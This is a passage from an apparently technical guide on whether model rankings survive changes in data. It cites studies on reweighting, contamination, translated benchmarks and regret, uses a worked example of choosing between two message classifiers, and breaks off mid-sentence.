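*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changes the mix of test items by whole categories. It sorts the items of 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and culture, and compares 15 open models. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 had one order on science and the opposite order on art and sports. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points within subjects. Sampling error accounts for some of the within-subject gap, because positive and negative errors don't cancel when absolute differences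 are averaged. A mix designed for a legal chatbot put a different model first than a general mix did, but one designed for a guide to traditional Korean art left the top two unchanged.

Larger reversals appear in LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted about 136,000 votes from mid-2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. In most categories, including server administration, the ranking resembled the overall one, with a rank correlation of up to about 0.93. In data processing the correlation was 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. That category was the most extreme of several dozen, so luck probably exaggerates the difference. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty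 Quantification* (2026) calculated uncertainty intervals for rankings by category and found that many apparent differences between models were not statistically meaningful.

### What reweighting cannot repair

The guarantee for a model that leads in every stratum covers only changes in the shares of the defined strata. Suppose 25 of the company's 40 complaints are about deliveries and 15 about bills, and that B's seven wins are all on deliveries and A's single win is on a bill. Then a price rise increases the share of complaints that are about bills to 90%. If the gaps within these two groups hold, A leads by about three points on complaints as well as by 7.5 on other texts, so B no longer overtakes it, whatever share of the texts are complaints. The company couldn't have learned this from its test set, because one win on 15 texts is very weak evidence that A is better on bills.

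A model's lead can also shrink as details within the strata change. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) compared a decision tree with a simple linear rule on a bank's personal loans. The tree was better at first, but its advantage shrank as the bank's customers changed. The loans ran for two years, so much of that advantage would have gone by the time the bank had a full set of outcomes to build the models on. Hand argues that simple rules capture the broad features of the data, which are more likely to last.

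The company has no old results to reweight for new kinds of message, but it can calculate how far A would have to trail B on them to lose its overall lead. If a share $q$ of messages is new and A keeps its three-point lead on the rest, B overtakes A only if A trails by more than $3(1-q)/q$ points on the new messages. That is 57 points if 5% of messages are new, 27 if 10% are, and 12 if 20% are. A few messages about a new product are therefore unlikely to change the order, but a new channel that brings in a fifth of the messages could easily do so.

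A change in the labelling rules can turn right answers into wrong ones. Hand gives the example of a bank that counts customers as defaulting when they are three months behind with payments, and may later change this to four months. Suppose the company broadens its definition of a complaint. On 15 of the texts that staff labelled "other", A agreed with staff and B answered "complaint". A broader rule would relabel borderline texts like these, and four such changes are enough to put B ahead, as with the wrong labels discussed earlier. The remedy is to relabel the test set under the new rule, rewrite the prompts to match it and run both models again.

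Faults in the data can look like a change in the customers. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated two changes for a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In the first, the share of users who listened less grew. In the second, a fault recorded zero activity for half of the users. Both changes lowered the recorded activity. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score.

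| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old users to match the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting worked very well when the population had changed, but did worse than no correction when the records were faulty. The company would have faulty records if its email system began to cut off long messages. Reweighting the test set towards short messages would then be a mistake, because a long complaint that breaks off before it reaches the problem differs from one that was short to begin with. Someone should read a few dozen recent messages before reweighting anything.

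### Ranking without labels

Several methods try to predict performance on new data without labelling any of it. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested one approach on offensive tweets from 15 American cities and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. They first trained or prompted a classifier. A second model then learned from the classifier's right and wrong answers to predict which new texts the classifier would get wrong. The researchers counted the predicted errors to estimate the classifier's accuracy in each city or category, then ranked the cities or categories by that estimate.

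On the tweets, the rankings from the best error predictors had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.63 with the true rankings. On the reviews, the best predictor reached 0.39, and most were near zero or negative. Gemma-3-12B, the best predictor on the tweets, averaged −0.02 on the reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of the true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points between cities but only 1.5 between product categories. When they artificially widened the spread, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

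These rankings compare how one fixed classifier is likely to do in different places. The company could use them to see that A will probably do worse on chat than on email, and so decide where staff should label first. It couldn't use them to see whether A or B is better on chat. It could run the method once for each model and compare the estimates, but this would work poorly for close competitors, because a small error in either estimate would be enough to reverse their order.

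In *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) rank models by scoring them on labelled data sets that resemble the new setting. They worked on recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, and found that data sets more similar to the new setting preserved the order better. The company could likewise give most attention to its labelled texts from the channel that looks most like the new one. This assumes that the features that make two channels look alike are also the ones that make the models fail.

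### A procedure for the company

1. List the likely changes, such as more complaints, a new channel, a new product or a new labelling rule. Give each a plausible range.
2. Score A and B in every stratum that could grow or shrink, and note where the lead changes sign.
3. Reweight to the extremes of the plausible range. The lead is linear in the shares, so its lowest value is always at an edge.
4. Hold out whole sources or periods, as in the grouped and time-based splits described earlier, and check whether the leads within strata persist.
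5. Label a small sample from the place of use.

For the third step, the company can estimate the new share of complaints, $p$, without labels if it assumes label shift. A flags 60% of complaints and 10% of other texts, so it should flag a share $0.1 + 0.5p$ of all messages. If it flags 26% in December, complaints make up about 32%. B should then flag about 36%. If B's rate implies a very different share of complaints, something besides that share has probably changed, and the class-by-class results may no longer hold.

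The fifth step needs the fewest assumptions. As before, staff need to label only the messages on which the two models disagree, which would be about 60 of 460 random December messages. If B is right on 40 of those 60, the p-value is about 0.01, and the company has a good reason to switch, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

With more than two candidates, it is less obvious which messages to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) presents Select-LLM, a method that chooses the most informative ones. On 23 data sets, it found the best model with fewer labels than the strongest alternative, in one case 81.8% fewer. The company would still need a separate random sample to estimate the winner's accuracy.

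Unlabelled messages can make that estimate more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled items with 1,000 unlabelled ones, using the probabilities that the classifiers output to infer how likely each label is for the unlabelled items. The resulting estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled items alone. The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so the company would have to label December messages rather than use the texts from March.

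## How often rankings have held on new data

The company can calculate which changes in its messages would put B ahead of A, but it can't know which of them will happen. Researchers have scored the same models on two sets of data and compared the rankings. The order usually held when the new data closely resembled the old. It was much less reliable when the task or subject matter changed, and models with similar scores swapped places far more often than the published correlations suggest.

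### Rebuilt test sets

The mildest change is a new test set built the same way as the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order on both.

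The better models also lost less accuracy on the new tests. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet it became about 1.1 points. If developers had fitted their models to the old test images, the top scorers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images were harder. Their explanation is consistent with the Kaggle results of Roelofs and colleagues, who found little overfitting to public test sets.

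Language models can also do worse on a rebuilt test because of *contamination*, meaning that the old questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8k, the school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, with scores on GSM1k, a new set built to match it. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. A harder test would lower every model's score, so a drop is stronger evidence of contamination when it is much larger than other models' drops.

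Unequal drops can change the order. Yi-6B-Chat led Phind-CodeLlama by 1.8 points on the old problems and trailed it by 1.3 on the new ones, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models with the largest drops, only this one reversed. But those ten all lost between 4.9 and 8.0 points, so the gap between any two could change by at most 3.1 points, whereas a model that lost nothing could have overtaken several of them.

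*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites work showing that the usual check for contamination, which looks for word sequences shared between the training data and the test, can miss reworded test questions. The company's private messages are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. If the company had doubts, it could test A on 200 new messages from the same inbox, but a drop of less than about seven points could easily be chance.

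Salaudeen and Hardt tested a larger change with ImageNot, a data set designed as an alternative to ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that six well-known learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet produced similar gains when trained on ImageNot. This is evidence that good training methods stay good on new data, but it is less relevant to a company that chooses among finished models and never retrains them.

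### The line between old and new scores

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for a general pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. In many cases the models lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

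Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the *probit* transform, which turns a share into a position on the normal curve (84% becomes 0.99) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If every model lies exactly on a line with a positive slope, their order can't change, however far the scores fall. For example, if a change in the messages lowered both A and B by 0.3 on this scale, A would fall from 84% to 75.6% and B from 81% to 71.8%, so A's lead would grow slightly.

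The table shows how well a line fitted in some of their cases. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the transformed new scores that the line accounts for.

| Old data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source, same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
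| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Animal photographs, pre-trained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On the animal photographs, the line relating old scores to new ones was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch. Two models with the same old score could therefore have quite different new scores. By analogy, a prompted model and a fine-tuned one that tie on the company's March messages might not tie on its December messages.

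The pattern failed badly on tissue samples, where models had to spot tumours in slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models evidently depended on those details. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. It shrank, but did not disappear, when they heavily altered the training images to make the models less sensitive to such details. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern.

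How often old and new scores fall on a line depends on which data sets researchers choose to study. If every model follows the line on a pair of data sets, that pair is a poor test of robustness, because the new scores add almost no information to the old ones. Most of these models had also been trained on the old kind of data. A prompted language model hasn't been trained on the company's messages, so these results are only indirect evidence about A and B.

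### How the correlation can turn negative

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that better scores on old data can go with worse scores on new data. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and gave some training images the wrong label. They trained the networks until they matched every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on new images with correct labels, where colour was a weaker clue. Accuracy on the old and new data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on one rose as accuracy on the other fell.

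They found the same on satellite images, using more than 400 training runs. They linked the type of object to its region and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among models that had completely memorised the noisy labels, and positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when the models had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

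A model can reproduce a wrong label only by relying on details unrelated to the right answer. These *nuisance features* do little harm until the data change, when their combined effects can outweigh the real signal.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose the class by the sign of the total. Suppose a classifier gives the same weight $w$ to each of $m$ nuisance features. The change in the data moves each of these by $\gamma$ on average in the direction that lowers the total, with spread $\sigma$. Let $C$ be the highest total that any item had before the change. If $m$ is large enough for the average push, $mw\gamma$, to be at least $C$, an item that the classifier used to put correctly in the positive class now gets the wrong label with probability at least

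$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,(\gamma - C/(mw))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $C = 10w$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 34% for 30 nuisance features and 89% for 50. More training data can make this worse, because at the same label error rate a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old data and lowered it on the new data.

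These experiments needed a lot of label noise, misleading clues and complete memorisation, so they show what can happen, not what usually happens. Sanyal and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the positive pattern in most, but not all, of the data sets and settings they examined. If a fine-tuned candidate memorised the company's labelling mistakes, its lead on the March messages would be a poor guide to how it would rank in December.

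### Language models on other tests

People often test language models in smaller languages by translating an English benchmark. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked whether translated benchmarks rank models in the same order as tests written in the language itself. They ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU questions and on seven native tests.

| Native test | Questions | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order (approx.) | Shared models in the top five |
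|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 545 | 0.89 | 6% | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 6% | 5 |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 534 | 0.87 | 7% | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | 8% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 668 | 0.82 | 9% | 3 |
| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 224 | 0.72 | 14% | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden | 1,292 | 0.51 | 25% | 3 |

The translated questions were a good substitute for exams on similar school and university subjects, but a poor one for questions about Swedish people and events. Local content can't be the whole explanation, since the Norwegian quiz is also about local culture. Only the Swedish facts test required free-text answers, which may have lowered its tau. The smaller Estonian test has only 224 questions, so sampling error could explain part of its lower figure.

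Much of the agreement comes from differences in the models' general ability. The smallest models had fewer than 1.7 billion parameters and the largest at least 70 billion, and a large model will outscore a tiny one on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated scores helped to predict the native ones after accounting for each model's size and its reading score in that language. The translated scores clearly helped for four tests and less reliably for two. For the Swedish facts, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.24).

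Rankings can stay similar on new data even when scores drop. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models on sorting texts into 21 library subjects, using documents written by language models, passages from old books, and library catalogue records. Macro-F1 averaged over 21 of the models was 0.80 on the machine-written documents, 0.43 on the books and 0.52 on the catalogue records. The ranking on the machine-written documents had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on the books and 0.77 with the ranking on the records. The correlation between the rankings on the two human-written collections was 0.96. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 24 models, and the 95% interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

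The order changed much more when the task changed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ran 23 models on four well-known common-sense tests, revised versions of those tests, and eight tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes. Models moved an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places between a test and a task when ranked by accuracy, and 6.4 to 7.3 places when ranked by macro-F1, depending on the test. Random shuffling would move them 7.7 places on average, so the tests were often only slightly better than chance at predicting the order on a task. Typically, only about one of a test's top three models was also in a task's top three.

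The correlations behind these averages varied widely between tasks. WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. But several benchmarks had statistically significant negative correlations with macro-F1 on a task about implied meanings, so models that scored higher on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task. Most of the corrected versions of the benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had, and none was consistently better at predicting results on the tasks.

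Noise accounts for some of this disagreement. The eight tasks had between 31 and about 201 items each, so a model's score could have a standard error of nine points on the smallest task and 3.5 on the largest. Such errors pull correlations towards zero, but they wouldn't make them consistently negative. The false-belief task showed a strong correlation with only about 192 items. Some of the reversals therefore seem to be real, but the study's average displacement overstates how much the true rankings differed.

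### A judge in three languages

When a language model grades the answers, a change of language can affect the judge as well as the models. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same instructions. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 dialogues per model in each language. They report that the rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three languages (tau of at least 0.70). For coherence, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and they conclude that the judge can't be trusted to assess coherence in a new language.

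Their published averages don't support that conclusion about coherence. In Estonian, the order is GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 70B, Mixtral, Command-R and Llama 8B. In Finnish only the first two swap places, and in Hungarian the first two tie and the last two swap. Tau is therefore at least 0.8 for every pair of languages. An appendix to the paper also describes the Finnish and Hungarian rankings as stable. The top two models scored between 2.97 and 2.99 in all three languages, so the judge's scores barely separated them.

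The evidence of instability is stronger for another measure, in which the judge tried to guess the settings behind each dialogue, such as the industry or the customer's problem. GPT-4.1-mini came first in Estonian with 0.62 but scored 0.34 in Finnish, where Llama 70B led. Six of the 15 pairs of models changed order, based on the published averages. Chung and Freienthal's design makes it hard to tell whether the judge or the models' writing changed between languages.

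### A test slice that ranked models backwards

A test from the same source can rank models backwards if it mostly measures something else. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems with pictures, using eleven versions of the training procedure. Fu used a set of 319 problems to check general ability for several rounds of the project before comparing it with 477 problems from an unrelated source. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.74. A set of 800 hard problems from the training source predicted results on the unrelated problems well, with a correlation of 0.89.

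The version that scored highest on the 319 old problems, with 32.6%, came last of the eleven on the new ones. The version that came second on the new problems had scored only 19.7% on the old set. Fu attributes this to the 69% of old problems that were multiple-choice questions with four options, on which every version did about as well as guessing. The untrained model tended to reply with a single letter and was sometimes right by chance. Versions that had learned to reason step by step more often reasoned to a wrong answer, so models that had not changed tended to score higher. This explanation is plausible, but Fu did not check it by separating the multiple-choice questions from the rest.

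The ranking reversed more between two groups of versions than within them. Six versions scored between 30.6% and 32.9% on the new problems and averaged 22% on the old set, while the other five scored between 27.0% and 29.1% and averaged 28%. Fu trained each version only once, and earlier runs suggest that repeating the training would move a score by 2.4 to 2.7 points, so the order within each group means little.

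Fu also nearly drew a false conclusion from a scoring error. One version answered 141 multiple-choice questions with a letter followed by the value, and the automatic scorer marked all of them wrong. Rescoring the full replies with a language model raised its score on the old set from 6.9% to 15.7%. Anyone comparing two models should therefore read a sample of the replies marked wrong before concluding that the models have changed places.

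### Training every model before testing

Two tests may also rank models differently because some models have trained on more problems in one test's format. Those models will score higher on that test than equally able models with less of that training. *Train-before-test*, a method proposed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reduces this advantage by giving every model the same training on the task before scoring it.

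A simple calculation shows why this brings rankings into agreement. Suppose a model's score on a test is its general ability plus its familiarity with that test, and that familiarity with one test is unrelated to familiarity with another. If ability and familiarity each vary between models with a standard deviation of five points, the scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and the tests rank about a third of model pairs in opposite orders. If training reduces the standard deviation of familiarity to two points, the correlation rises to 0.86 and the share of pairs in opposite orders falls to about 17%.

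Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a version that needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a right answer. They then have it answer each unlabelled test question many times and reward the answers that match its majority answer. The model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, disagreed with each other before this training and largely agreed afterwards. Rankings on two sets with similar formats agreed both before and after.

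Several teams had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model, and their versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel trained all these models for the test, the gap almost disappeared, though versions that had learned from a much stronger model kept an advantage.

The choice of training data can matter more than the choice of model. When Wang and Heckel used ordinary fine-tuning on labelled solutions, one model's accuracy varied by more than 16 points across four training sets. With their own method, which uses a single example, it varied by less than one point across three choices of that example. When they trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had probably not just fitted the particular questions.

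A company should rank models after fine-tuning if it plans to fine-tune the one it picks, and before fine-tuning if it will only write a prompt, because a model's earlier exposure to the task will also help it in use. Fine-tuning shrinks the gaps between models, which makes them harder to tell apart on a test set of 200 texts.

### Why a high correlation says little about the top few

A correlation depends on how far models stray from a common order relative to how much they differ overall. Adding a few very weak models to a comparison therefore raises the correlation, even if the leading models are no easier to rank. Similarly, if a line fits a wide range of models with an $R^2$ of 0.99, keeping only models within a narrower range of ability lowers the $R^2$, because the scatter around the line stays the same while there is less variation for the line to account for.

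| Spread of the models compared | $R^2$ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.99 | 3% |
| A third of the full spread | 0.92 | 9% |
| A tenth of the full spread | 0.50 | 25% |

These figures assume roughly normal scores. They show that close competitors can frequently swap ranks even when the line is nearly perfect, and close competitors are usually the only models a company has trouble choosing between.

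Bommarito's results show the same effect. Removing the three weakest models lowered the correlation between performance on the machine-written documents and on the catalogue records from 0.77 to 0.66. Bommarito also tested models on sorting documents by subject and by genre. The correlation between performance on these two tasks was only 0.45 for the first nine models run, which were all small, but 0.82 for all 24.

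In Bommarito's published scores for all 24 models on those two tasks, 48 of the 276 pairs of models (17%) are in opposite orders, but among the 11 models with the best subject scores, 19 of 55 pairs (35%) are. EmbeddingGemma came first on both tasks. Without it, 19 of the remaining 45 pairs (42%) disagree, which is not much better than tossing a coin for each pair. A library that wanted the best model would have chosen the same one from either task, but a library that had to choose between the runners-up would have learned very little about their order on one task from their order on the other.

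The common-sense study's average correlations were below 0.4 even though its models ranged from one to 72 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence that its rankings fail to carry over than the same correlations among similar models would be.

### Telling reversals from noise

Two test sets can rank the same models differently even when both come from the same source. Suppose A really is three points better than B, and the company scores both models on two separate sets of 200 texts from the same inbox. Each set has an 88% chance of putting A ahead, so the chance that the two sets disagree is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%. If A is only one point better, the chance is 45%. Counting such disagreements as effects of new data would make rankings look much less stable than they are.

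*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) shows how few reversals may remain after a check for noise. It ranked 16 models that match images with text by three measures of how much performance each model retained. It compared rankings across measures rather than data sets, but noise can cause reversals in both cases. Across the three pairs of measures, 31, 20 and 39 of the 120 pairs of models changed order. A reversal counted as robust only if each model was significantly better than the other by one of the two measures. Only 2, 1 and 4 of the reversals were robust, even though the test had 5,000 queries.

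That standard is strict, so some of the reversals that failed it may be real. It can still detect real reversals, though. When the researchers compared one of the models' original scores with the three measures of retention, they found 11, 6 and 9 robust reversals, respectively, between models from different families. These reversals aren't surprising, because scoring well originally and retaining a large share of that score are different qualities.

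A and B would pass this test on two sets of 200 texts only if A led by about five points in March and B led by about five in December. A weaker but still useful test is whether the lead changed at all. If A led by three points in March and B led by three in December, the lead would have moved by six points, with a standard error of 3.6. A change that large would happen by chance about one time in ten if the true lead had stayed the same.

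Most of the studies that found stable rankings used far larger tests than the company's 200 texts. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, Bommarito's subject test has 12,504 documents, and the translated exams have about 2,800 questions each. Their results therefore mainly show how often the models' *true* order holds on new data. The company's ranking has additional error because its test is so small.

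The table combines the two. It assumes that A led by three points in March, and that by December the true lead may have grown or shrunk by a typical amount (one standard deviation). It does not correct for A having been the best of six.

| Typical change in the true lead | Chance that A is still better, 200 March texts | Chance that A is still better, 2,000 March texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | Over 99% |
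| 2 points | 82% | 92% |
| 5 points | 70% | 72% |

Nobody knows how much one model's lead over another typically changes in the company's inbox. As a rough guide, the gap between Yi-6B-Chat and Phind-CodeLlama moved by 3.1 points between two sets of arithmetic problems meant to be alike, though part of that was noise. If leads typically change by two points, labelling more March texts is still worthwhile. If they change by five, labelling ten times as many March texts would add only two percentage points to the company's confidence in A, and staff would do better to label messages from December.

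## Choosing and reporting when the leading models are close

After all these checks the company may still not know whether A or B is more accurate, but it must use one of them to sort its messages. It can choose A on much weaker evidence than it would need to tell other people that A is the best model. If B is slightly better, using A means a few extra mistakes, but the published claim would be false.

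### What a wrong choice costs

The *regret* of a choice is the gap in true score between the chosen model and the best one. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) aims to minimise this gap when searching large public collections of models under a fixed budget.

Suppose one of two models is truly better by $\Delta$ points, and the company picks whichever scores higher on its test. If the difference between the scores has standard error $s$, then

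$$\text{expected regret} \approx \Delta \times \Phi(-\Delta/s),$$

where $\Phi(-\Delta/s)$ is the chance, from the normal curve, that the worse model scores higher. For A and B, $s$ is 2.54 points.

| True gap | Chance of picking the worse model | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 42% | 0.21 points |
| 1 point | 35% | 0.35 points |
| 2 points | 22% | 0.43 points |
| 3 points | 12% | 0.36 points |
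| 5 points | 2% | 0.12 points |

Choosing the worse of two models is common when the gap between them is small, but little performance is lost. Such mistakes become rare as the gap grows. With 200 texts, the expected regret of choosing between two such models is never more than about 0.43 points.

The company has seen A lead by three points. If it had no prior view about the gap, there is a 12% chance that B is better, and in that case B's lead is little more than a point on average. Choosing A therefore has an expected regret of about 0.15 points, or 150 extra mistakes in 100,000 messages, while choosing B has an expected regret of 3.15 points. These figures are too favourable to A because it was the best of six models. If the company instead assumes that true gaps between such models are centred on zero with a standard deviation of about three points, the chance that B is better rises to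 18%, but the expected regret of choosing A is still only 0.19 points. That regret is small enough for the company to choose A, but an 18% chance of being wrong is high for a published claim that A is better.

Regret grows with the number of candidates. If five of six models are equally good and the sixth is three points better, the sixth will score highest only about 63% of the time, and the expected regret is 1.1 points. Regret also depends on the population. In the evenly split inbox from earlier, the regret from choosing A is 3.75 points.

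*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports regret separately from the chance of identifying the best model, because the two goals differ. A wrong pick does little harm only if the remaining candidates are close, as figures from *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* illustrate. On a set of film reviews, when its method had enough labels to find the best model in 70% of trials, the model it picked was within 1.6% of the best score in 95% of trials. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the corresponding figure was 14.4%, presumably because much weaker models were still among the candidates.

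### Choosing on other grounds

When the leading models are too close to separate on accuracy, price is a sensible way to choose between them. If each mistake costs 50 cents of staff time, A's three-point lead is worth 1.5 cents per message, so B is the better buy if A costs over 1.5 cents more per message. Under the more cautious assumption above, A's likely lead is about 1.7 points, worth about 0.9 cents per message.

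The company could also choose the model with the higher accuracy on its worst class. In 1,000 messages, A would miss about 80 complaints and raise 80 false alarms, while B would miss 50 and raise 140. B's lowest class accuracy is 75%, against 60% for A, so B is the better choice if the company wants to avoid doing very badly on either class.

Staff should settle the rule for choosing between close models before they see the scores, or they may pick the rule that favours the model they already like. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set a minimum performance target in advance, based on how they will use the labels. If both models reach the target, the company can take the cheaper one and stop rewriting prompts.

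*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives some support for deciding by price. In that study, 13 models and three people labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent medium-sized and large models agreed with the people about equally well, and open models did about as well as proprietary ones.

Similar averages don't make models interchangeable, though. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro. Even among models with more than 60% accuracy, pairs gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. (On some of those, both models were wrong in different ways.)

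### Labelling more messages without biasing the scores

Before paying for more labels, staff should read the 26 texts that only one model got right. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed far more on texts that people also disagreed about. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one unclear task, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If many of the 26 texts could reasonably carry either label, the company has to decide what counts as a complaint before it can judge which model finds complaints better.

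If the rule is clear, the company can again use most of its new labels on messages where the two leading models disagree. To measure accuracy as well as the lead, it also needs to label a random sample of the messages on which they agree. Suppose it runs both models on 1,000 random December messages, then labels all 130 on which they disagree and a random tenth of the rest.

| | Messages | Labelled | A right | B right |
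|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 130 | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| Models agree | 870 | 87 | 76 | 76 |

The raw scores on the 217 labelled messages are 72% for A and 58% for B, which makes both models look bad and A's lead look enormous. To remove the bias, each labelled message must count as one divided by its chance of being chosen:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

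Here $N$ is the number of messages, 1,000. $Y_i$ is 1 for a right answer, and $\pi_i$ is 1 for messages on which the models disagree and 0.1 for the others. A's score is then (80 + 760)/1,000, or 84%, and B's is 81%. Compared with labelling 217 messages chosen at random, this method lowers the standard error of A's lead from 2.4 points to 1.1, but raises the standard error of A's accuracy from 2.5 points to 3.2.

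This correction requires every message to have had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. Some efficient methods do not meet this condition. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) picks the most informative items one at a time to find the best of several classifiers, and *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* does the same for language models. At each step, the second method labels the item on which the models still likely to be best give the least similar answers, then updates each model's probability of being best. With such methods, estimating the winner's accuracy requires a separate random sample.

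Staff should also decide the number of labels in advance. If they test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will find a "significant" difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time.

### Dropping weak candidates in rounds

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes two ways to test poor candidates on fewer items. Successive rejects tests every remaining model on the same number of new items, drops the one with the lowest average, and repeats until one is left. Sequential halving works the same way but drops about half of the remaining models each round. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) used sequential halving to choose among adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that fit a model to a task. With up to 200 test items per task, halving cut the number of evaluations by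 more than half and gave comparable results.

The company would save very little by eliminating models early, because one human label scores all six models at once and running a model on a short message costs almost nothing. Elimination saves human effort when someone must judge each model's output separately, as with summaries or translations. If people can make 600 such judgements, an even split gives each of six models 100. With elimination, all six could get 33 each, the best three another 67 each, and the best two another 100 each, so the finalists are compared on 200 items. The risk is that a good model does badly by chance in the first round and is eliminated.

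All the models in a round should answer the same items. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* warns that rankings become noisy when, by chance, one model gets easy questions and another gets hard ones. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem is worse if the hard items come first, because models that drop out early have seen only hard items and their averages are too low. To correct this, Zouhar and colleagues estimate a quality for each model and a difficulty for each item, predict the missing scores, and average every model's scores over the same full list.

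Predictions can introduce a bias of their own. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for it by checking predictions on randomly drawn items. In the simplest version, a model has $m$ of $n$ items left to answer, and the next one comes at random from those $m$:

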